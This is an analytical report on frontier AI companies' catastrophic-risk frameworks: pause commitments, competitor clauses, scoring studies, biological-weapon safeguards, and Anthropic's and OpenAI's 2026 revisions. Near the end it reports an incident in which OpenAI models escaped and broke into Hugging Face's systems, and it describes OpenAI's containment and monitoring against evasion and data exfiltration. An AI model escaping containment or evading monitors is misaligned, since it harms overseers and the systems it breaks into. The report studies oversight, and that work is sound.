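The EU's code of practice describes how companies can meet their duties under its AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models define tiers of risk for each major danger. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company can't declare that its current model is already in the top tier. In its compliance framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and to consider every six months whether its report on its most capable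 models needs updating.

These laws have not visibly led companies to publish frameworks they would otherwise not have published. METR's December 2025 edition discussed SB 53 and the EU code but still found only twelve frameworks. Nearly all the large American developers had published theirs before the laws required it, and most of the signatories that had not are based in other countries. The laws probably do more to keep companies from abandoning their frameworks. A developer covered by SB 53 can no longer withdraw its framework when competition gets harder, and breaking its own rules may now be illegal as well as bad for its reputation.

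SB 53 requires developers to explain their thresholds and follow their frameworks, but developers still write those frameworks, and the law doesn't set the level of danger at which they must stop. METR lists eight revisions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, including one in February 2026 that dropped the company's pause commitment. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calls this a kind of failure that current laws cannot address. Anthropic and OpenAI have also each written a separate document for legal compliance, which leaves them freer to change voluntary commitments that go beyond the law.

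According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the law to go further and turn commitments like OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's RSP into mandatory safety bars, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. A developer could then no longer lower the bar by revising its own policy.

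## Did the copied frameworks constrain anyone?

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons because a new model was at or near one of their thresholds. But many of the companies' other commitments were vague, and some companies published safety results late or not at all. None had announced stopping a training run because of its framework.

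### Six frameworks compared

The table shows six frameworks as they stood in late 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. "Mass-casualty weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Dangers covered | Promise to stop | Outside review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mass-casualty weapons, hacking, automated AI research | "We will pause training" until security is adequate | Yearly check of procedures | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
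| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | "Halt further development" at the Critical level | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board may reverse |
| Google DeepMind | Mass-casualty weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | No public release until an internal body accepts the safety case | "May engage" outsiders | "Appropriate governance function" |
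| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking | "We will stop development" at the critical level | Experts consulted "where relevant" | A leadership team |
| xAI | Mass-casualty weapons, hacking, loss of control | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system | Optional | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Mass-casualty weapons, hacking, advanced autonomy | "We will pause development and deployment" | No firm commitment | Designated senior executives |

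All six companies cover biological weapons, and most define the danger by what a model would let an unskilled person do. According to the extracts METR collected, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also uses a fixed baseline, the harm expected in a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline stops the threshold from rising each time a rival releases a more dangerous model. But none of the three companies defined how much help is significant or meaningful, so honest experts could disagree about whether the same test results put a model over the threshold.

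A few thresholds were more exact. OpenAI would classify a model's ability to improve AI as Critical if, for several months, the model produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. xAI relied on numbers more than the others did. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders could check a model against these limits, but the MASK limit was loose enough to allow a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases.

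The companies were less definite about the safeguards themselves. Anthropic required an ASL-3 model to have several layers of defence, and required tests showing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help from it. OpenAI listed possible safeguards but warned readers not to treat the list as definitive. Google listed measures that its safeguards "may include".

Their promises to stop also differed. Anthropic would pause the training of any model at least as capable as one it could not yet secure. OpenAI would halt development of a model with a Critical ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, so it could change the rule before the rule applied. Google made no comparable promise. Its deployment safeguards against misuse must be in place before it releases a model, but not before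 it trains the model further. It requires security for the weights of a dangerous model, but may accept any level that it "otherwise" judges adequate.

At each company, executives would usually decide whether it had kept its promises. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject the recommendations, though a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked.

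### When rivals are less careful

In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its framework, which lets the company change its safeguards according to what rivals do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere, since someone ChatGPT refuses to help can ask the other model. But to use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed such a system, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

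Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 50 percent. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60 percent if it thought this would add little to the danger, and so could a third developer with the same clause. Neither could go as low as 50 percent, so they could not keep weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, but the least careful developer would determine how far the others could go.

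Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic threats from AI. The clause also has a reasonable defence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. The careful company could then lose customers by holding to a strict rule, without making anyone much safer.

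The clause's conditions may matter less than they seem to, because OpenAI also considers rivals' conduct in its ordinary decisions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not apply the clause's conditions to this step.

Google introduced a similar allowance in September 2025. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It can also accept a level of security for its model weights because other companies apply the same level to similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to announce when it relies on these comparisons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps both allowances but tightens the wording around them. It now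 presents as requirements what were previously examples of how a dangerous model might become acceptable.

Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios in its framework and Meta could not reduce the danger. Read literally, the promise no longer applies once a rival's model can do the same thing, because Meta's model is then no longer unique. Anthropic's framework also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had already created the danger.

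A competitor clause can be compatible with a norm, since people follow norms partly because others do. But OpenAI's clause lets the company weaken its safeguards when a rival is careless, without requiring it to strengthen them when a rival is more careful. Google goes further in doubting what one company can achieve alone, writing that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This could be an appeal to rivals to join in, but it also gives Google a reason not to go first.

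### Scoring the documents

METR's list of common elements is the simplest way to compare all twelve frameworks. It records whether each framework contains certain elements and quotes the relevant wording. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Fewer set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities. The companies therefore differ most on the elements most likely to interfere with their plans.

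METR's count shows whether companies chose the same headings, but not how strongly they committed themselves. It includes both G42, which wrote that it "must" pause further development of a model it cannot secure, and NVIDIA, which mentioned "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has tried to measure the strength of the commitments. Its first ratings, in 2024, used everything the companies had published, including research papers. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored only the frameworks, because a research paper may describe something a company did only once. They gave each company between 0 and 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Commitments worded as "we will" scored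 higher than those worded as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The researchers expected a young industry to fall short of the standard they chose, and they awarded points for describing a process whether or not it was a good one, so the scores don't show how safe these companies are compared with an established industry such as airlines.

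The study by Stelling and colleagues is more useful for showing how far companies had copied each other's best ideas. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could have borrowed most easily because other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions about training and release, and the company scored 75 percent on that criterion. No other company scored above 25 percent, and eight scored zero. Anthropic was also the only company to set both a time limit and a computing limit after which it must test a model again. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for how often they promised to test.

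The general design of Anthropic's policy spread, but its most specific provisions mostly did not. OpenAI is a partial exception. In April 2025 it began writing separate reports on what a model can do and on how well its safeguards work, and noted that this "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". It also said Meta's framework had informed its criteria for which dangers to track. Rivals evidently read each other's frameworks and sometimes adopted procedures from them.

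Some of SaferAI's scores are hard to reconcile with the companies' wording. On promises to halt development, xAI received 50 percent for writing that it "may" shut down a system, while Microsoft received 25 percent or less for writing that it "will pause". The criterion also rewards detail about when and how a company would stop, which may explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that such scores involve judgement, and that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

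### Scoring the companies

Other studies come closer to measuring what companies do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments to the US government, which preceded most of the frameworks. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed 76 percent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

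OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, and the average was 53. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of them scored zero. A zero doesn't necessarily mean poor security, because those companies had never promised to publish the details and some had good reasons to keep them secret. The full marks that fourteen companies got for labelling AI-generated images and sound can also be misleading, because many of them didn't make models that produce either.

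The study also cannot show that signing changed any company's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed next averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. The only safety-related reporting indicator that every company met was describing what its models can do, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway.

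The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, including model tests, company documents and survey answers. Anthropic again received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F. The reviewers found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". They wanted measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release.

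| Company | SaferAI score for its framework | White House commitments shown in public | Index grade for safety framework | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | C- | D+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded | Not graded |
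| xAI | 16% | Not a signatory | D | F |

The three assessments agree fairly well about who leads, but they measure different things. Google scores slightly below Meta when SaferAI grades only their frameworks, but well above Meta when reviewers also consider research and testing. A company's framework is therefore an unreliable guide to how careful the company is. The index covers more conduct than the other two assessments, but its grades are averages of personal judgements by reviewers who each decided how to weigh the evidence. The index also can't show whether a company behaves well because of its framework, because of a rival, or because its staff would have insisted anyway.

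### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic gave the clearest example of a framework affecting a product. When it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had not established that the model could help a novice make a weapon. But its policy required these safeguards unless Anthropic was confident that a model fell well short of that threshold, and with Opus 4 it no longer was. In one trial, people with access to the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet.

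The new safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers about making mass-casualty weapons. Classifiers use computing power that Anthropic could otherwise sell, and they sometimes block legitimate researchers. In tests Anthropic had published earlier that year, one version made the model about 24 percent more expensive to run and slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic also tightened security, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights.

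This was adoption in substance, because Anthropic accepted a recurring cost on its most important product. Anthropic announced no delay to the release, but it had been developing the classifiers for months, so the release of Opus 4 does not show whether it would have held back a finished model if the safeguards had not been ready.

OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the system as having High biological capability, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used automated systems to monitor conversations, and prepared to ban users who tried to misuse the agent. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for weapons-related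 knowledge, which is meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous, and described the safeguards it had applied.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acted on similar thresholds within about eleven weeks. The simplest explanation for the timing is that their models were improving at about the same rate and all three had written their thresholds before Opus 4 appeared. OpenAI and Google may also have been following Anthropic, but neither named it as the reason for acting when they did. Anthropic probably made it harder for them to argue that such safeguards would ruin a product.

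The frameworks also did not make every rival do the same. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. But on July 9, between Anthropic's release and OpenAI's, it released its flagship model, Grok 4, without a model card, the developer's report describing a model's tests and limits. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied to critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a model card in August.

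Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of these safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues looked for proof in the frameworks that each company's measures against misuse were strong enough to meet its own standard. No company scored above 25 percent. Some companies promised to test their safeguards under attack, but none specified in advance what results would be good enough and why those results would keep the danger acceptable.

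A framework may also have slowed OpenAI, which postponed its open-weight models in the summer of 2025 to run extra safety tests. But OpenAI would have had reason to be careful even without a framework, because it can't recall an open-weight model after release.

### Late reports and missed deadlines

Companies were less reliable about publishing their safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card until mid-April, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Critics objected that the public could already use the model. In August, a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

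In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the equivalent report, which it calls a system card. It said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. This is plausible, since OpenAI already had more capable models. But the episode shows that what a company has to publish depends heavily on its own definitions. In the framework it updated the next day, OpenAI promised to publish results for "major deployments", and it decides which deployments are major.

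Critics also complained that companies tested too quickly. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI argued in its framework that because it was releasing improved models more often, it needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional, slower expert studies to check them. This may be a sensible way to test many small updates, but it is less reassuring for a model with new abilities, because automated tests can only measure the dangers their designers thought of.

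Some companies missed deadlines for the frameworks themselves. Six of the Seoul signatories never published one. xAI published a draft in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and said it would release a revised version within three months, but the final version took six.

No government penalized these lapses at the time, and the main consequence was bad publicity. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. That is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, because violations are harder to prove when a company writes "may" instead of "will" in its framework.

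### Rules that changed before they applied

Companies also revised their frameworks when the rules were about to apply. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Protecting weights from people who need access to them for their work is very difficult, and Anthropic may have decided that the original rule was unrealistic. But outsiders had good reason to be suspicious of the timing, because the change let Anthropic avoid a delay if it did not meet the old standard.

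Anthropic also prepared for later dangers more slowly than it had first intended. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. By May 2025 it had said that a model would need more protection if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop mass-casualty weapons. However, Stelling and colleagues found no ASL-4 standard for securing or deploying such a model.

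xAI weakened its framework more plainly. Its February draft set specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. When xAI published the final version in August, a month after releasing Grok 4, those thresholds were gone. It had also dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, and now wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement where it had earlier promised to do so immediately.

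Google made its rules less exact in September 2025. Its previous framework had described one danger level as AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The new version kept "substantially" but removed the example. Google also stopped naming the internal councils responsible for decisions. But it broadened the framework by adding misalignment and manipulation to the dangers covered.

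OpenAI moved in the opposite direction on persuasion, which it had listed as a catastrophic risk in 2023 but removed from its framework in April 2025. According to Fortune, this made testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. OpenAI replied that persuasion did not meet its new definition of severe harm, and that it would address the problem through its rules for users and investigations of misuse. It also dropped a promise to keep a team looking for unforeseen kinds of danger. Nine of the twelve companies now score zero for committing to such a search, and the other three score no more than 10 percent.

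A company can revise its framework without retreating from its commitments. Companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience and probably set some thresholds in the wrong place. But a company correcting a mistake can publish the same new wording as one avoiding an inconvenient rule. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a record of each change and the reason for it. OpenAI included one in its 2025 framework, which at least lets outsiders argue about its reasons.

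### What companies adopted in substance

The leading companies actually adopted safeguards against biological misuse. These cost money, but they affect a narrow range of requests, and hardly any paying customers need the answers they block. This fits Amodei's argument that companies can prevent some of the worst misuse without making their models less commercially useful.

Companies also adopted pre-release testing in substance, at least for most of their flagship models. They ran the tests, and some acted on the results. They published the results less reliably, and the people who could stop a release almost always worked for the company. None of the twelve frameworks includes a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so most companies had not adopted that norm even in form.

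Promises about AI that escapes human control were still mostly formalities. In SaferAI's study, the median score for safeguards against this danger was 6 percent. Google described its rules on misalignment as exploratory and did not use them to decide whether a model was acceptable. OpenAI listed qualities a safe system might have, such as consistently following instructions, but did not say how it would measure them. These weaknesses may reflect ignorance more than bad faith, since researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that AI stays under human control.

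The pause commitments would have been the hardest part of the frameworks to keep. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that governments had not yet put a durable alternative in place.

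## Why did Anthropic drop its pause commitment, and what did rivals do next?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on February 24, 2026, almost two and a half years after making it and without ever having announced a pause under it. Its main reason was that a company should not promise to stop alone while rivals carry on. The first-mover argument is meant to answer a similar objection.

### How firm the promise was

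Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

The exceptions were less prominent. The first version, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second, in October 2024, had a much broader exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. An ordinary competitor could trigger this exception, so all of Anthropic's commitments were now conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people still believed the pause commitment was binding.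 GovAI writes that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic had loosened other rules too, as the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) shows. In October 2024 it extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin in its tests, since nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

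### What version 3.0 contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company promises to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it only recommends for the whole industry.

The two lists are similar for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, a danger Anthropic already knows how to handle. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as the ASL-3 protections it introduced in 2025, and it expects these safeguards to meet its recommendation for the industry. The lists differ for models that could help an expert team make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers protect these models to roughly the standard of Security Level 4, which comes from the research organisation RAND and is meant to stop theft by states. But Anthropic itself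 promises only to apply ASL-3-style protections to more uses and to share policy recommendations with governments.

Anthropic also raised the point at which automated AI research triggers special measures. Previously, the company would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 drops that threshold and keeps a higher one, which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

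In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals for improving its safeguards. It will grade its progress in public and try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report covering released models and the more dangerous models in use inside the company. In the report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. If part of the justification is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

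Outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must review some of these reports and may publish their criticisms, provided they don't reveal confidential information. None of the twelve frameworks in force at the end of 2025 had promised outsiders that freedom to publish. But Anthropic must arrange a review only if a model passes the high threshold for automated research and the company has cut important information from the public report. No Anthropic model met that condition in February.

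### The starting point reversed

An appendix sets out when safety concerns will still lead Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research. GovAI notes that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, but now starts from modest ones that it will strengthen if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead.

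| What Anthropic knows | Version 2 | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | Required safeguards, or a pause | A strong argument that the model is safe, or a delay while the lead lasts |
| Every leading rival has strong safeguards | Required safeguards, or a pause | Safeguards at least as good as theirs, or a delay |
| One leading rival has weak safeguards | May lower its own | Its own plan, with no promise to delay |
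| Too little to tell | Required safeguards, or a pause | Its own plan, with no promise to delay |

The last row may matter most, because doubt used to be a reason for caution and is now a reason to go ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often not know which situation it is in, and companies reveal little about their security or their unreleased models.

The starting point would also matter if every company adopted the same rule. If six developers all followed version 2, they would begin with strict safeguards, and none would have a reason to relax until another did. Under version 3.0, each would begin with its modest plan and wait for strong evidence that all the others were strict. Because each would be waiting for the others, they could stay there indefinitely, even if all six would prefer to be strict together.

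Anthropic's new policy includes a smaller commitment that could help safeguards spread between companies. If a rival introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. GovAI considers this a valuable addition and wants other companies to copy it.

### Anthropic's reasons

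Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, the first being that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing such tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are also available. Anthropic had applied its safeguards as a precaution, but it couldn't use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

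Anthropic's second reason is that governments have moved slowly and now prioritize competitiveness and growth. The third is that a single company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, RAND's highest standard, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

None of these reasons is enough by itself to justify dropping a promise to pause. The original policy required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't secure a dangerous model, and slow governments would seem to make a company's own promises more important. Anthropic's case therefore also depends on the claim that pausing alone would make the world less safe by leaving the lead to less careful developers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while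 competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a lone pause would do harm depends partly on how rivals and governments would react. GovAI suggests that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act together. They would be much less alarmed if a company admitted in a Risk Report that the danger was unacceptable and then released the model anyway. This is untested, because Anthropic dropped its commitment before it had to pause.

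TIME observed that no rival had made as overt a promise to pause, which is fair as a description of emphasis, but OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all written that they would stop development in some circumstances. Their promises applied to more distant dangers or left more to the company's judgement, so Anthropic could reasonably expect to reach its own limit first. Anthropic had wanted its approach to be "exportable", but rivals had not adopted the most demanding part, the commitment to pause, in a form that would reassure it.

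Pressure from the Pentagon does not appear to explain the change, although Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day Hegseth gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The new policy contained no concessions on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the Roadmap's goals to February 19, so the rewrite was under way before the ultimatum.

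### What Anthropic thought had worked

Anthropic also assessed the theory behind its original policy. It had hoped the policy would force its staff to build safeguards in time, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, create agreement about the risks when a model crossed a threshold, and lead to coordination with governments before the hardest safeguards became necessary.

Anthropic judged the first two hopes largely fulfilled. Having to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which proved affordable to run. Rivals had adopted similar frameworks, and some had added classifiers of their own. The other two had mostly failed. Crossing a threshold produced little agreement about the risks, and federal action remained a long-term project.

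This is Anthropic's assessment of its own influence, and the evidence that OpenAI and Google acted because of Anthropic is weaker than the company implies. Even if the assessment is accurate, it counts against the stronger form of the first-mover argument. Rivals adopted the parts of the policy that a company could sustain alone, but Anthropic dropped the pause commitment because it did not expect them to pause too.

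### The reaction

Mowshowitz and commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate the dangers of AI, criticized the change. According to GovAI, one complaint was that Anthropic had made the commitment appear more binding than it was. The change gave people who had believed the original commitment less reason to trust the new ones.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the lost promise mattered less than it appeared. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it could not build the required safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little danger even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the promise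 and explain why, which was the option they preferred.

The best argument for the new policy is that it encourages honesty about risk. Under the old one, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to buy very expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had a reason not to admit it. An admission now has much lighter consequences for Anthropic, but it also achieves less, because the company can describe a serious danger and continue.

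Williams and Freund still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. They noted that Anthropic would mostly be assessing its own work, and that it was unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its new, more modest commitments. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei later did, proposing federal legislation in 2026.

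### The policy after February

Anthropic soon softened the impression that it would never pause on its own. Version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in cases the appendix does not cover. This does not commit Anthropic to pausing, and the company described the changes as mostly clarifications.

The same version redefined the threshold for automated research. It is now met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at twice the speed expected without AI's help and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold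 improvement (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not achieve that, because doubling research effort need not double progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on July 8. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company reviews and redacts its reports. Anthropic had issued five versions of the policy in less than five months, so an outsider would have struggled to know which rule would apply to the next model.

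Anthropic has kept at least some of its new commitments. The August report sets out a long argument about whether its models might act against their developers' wishes, and includes the argument's weaknesses. In October the company said it had met one Roadmap goal almost three months early. The goal was an automated method of breaking through its own biological-weapons safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find flaws. Anthropic made that comparison itself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also promised in its October Roadmap to propose policy on the speed of AI research.

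Although it had dropped its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run in November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy earlier that month. A company can therefore pause without having promised to, but a promise is easier for rivals to plan around because they have no assurance that a voluntary pause will last.

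### OpenAI tightens its rules

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did, by adding its competitor clause. Fortune reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI can't have been copying Anthropic's version 3.0, although Anthropic's broader escape clause was already six months old.

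After February 2026, OpenAI mostly moved in the other direction. In May OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it began to rewrite that framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency to an incident in which its models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

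OpenAI added safeguards in the rewrite when it could have weakened its rules just as they were about to apply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 percent, which is a lot for a company short of chips.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the resulting system. Its main innovation is to treat a model as dangerous long before the public can use it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the document, explains that OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before entering each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety is insufficient.

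During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it does not trust training alone to make a model safe. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors everything they produce, and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Once staff start using a model for work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI therefore tests before then whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and after that watches especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

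These rules fill a gap in the older frameworks, most of which were strictest at release. They also resemble one of Anthropic's Roadmap goals, which is to keep central records of all its important AI development and have AI search them for signs of danger. But OpenAI attributes its changes to the Hugging Face incident. Its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee still oversee the decisions, so the stricter process has not given anyone else the power to stop a model.

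### Who copied the new parts?

GovAI had hoped that other companies would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps. When it wrote, no other frontier developer explained in a structured way why it was going ahead despite the risks.

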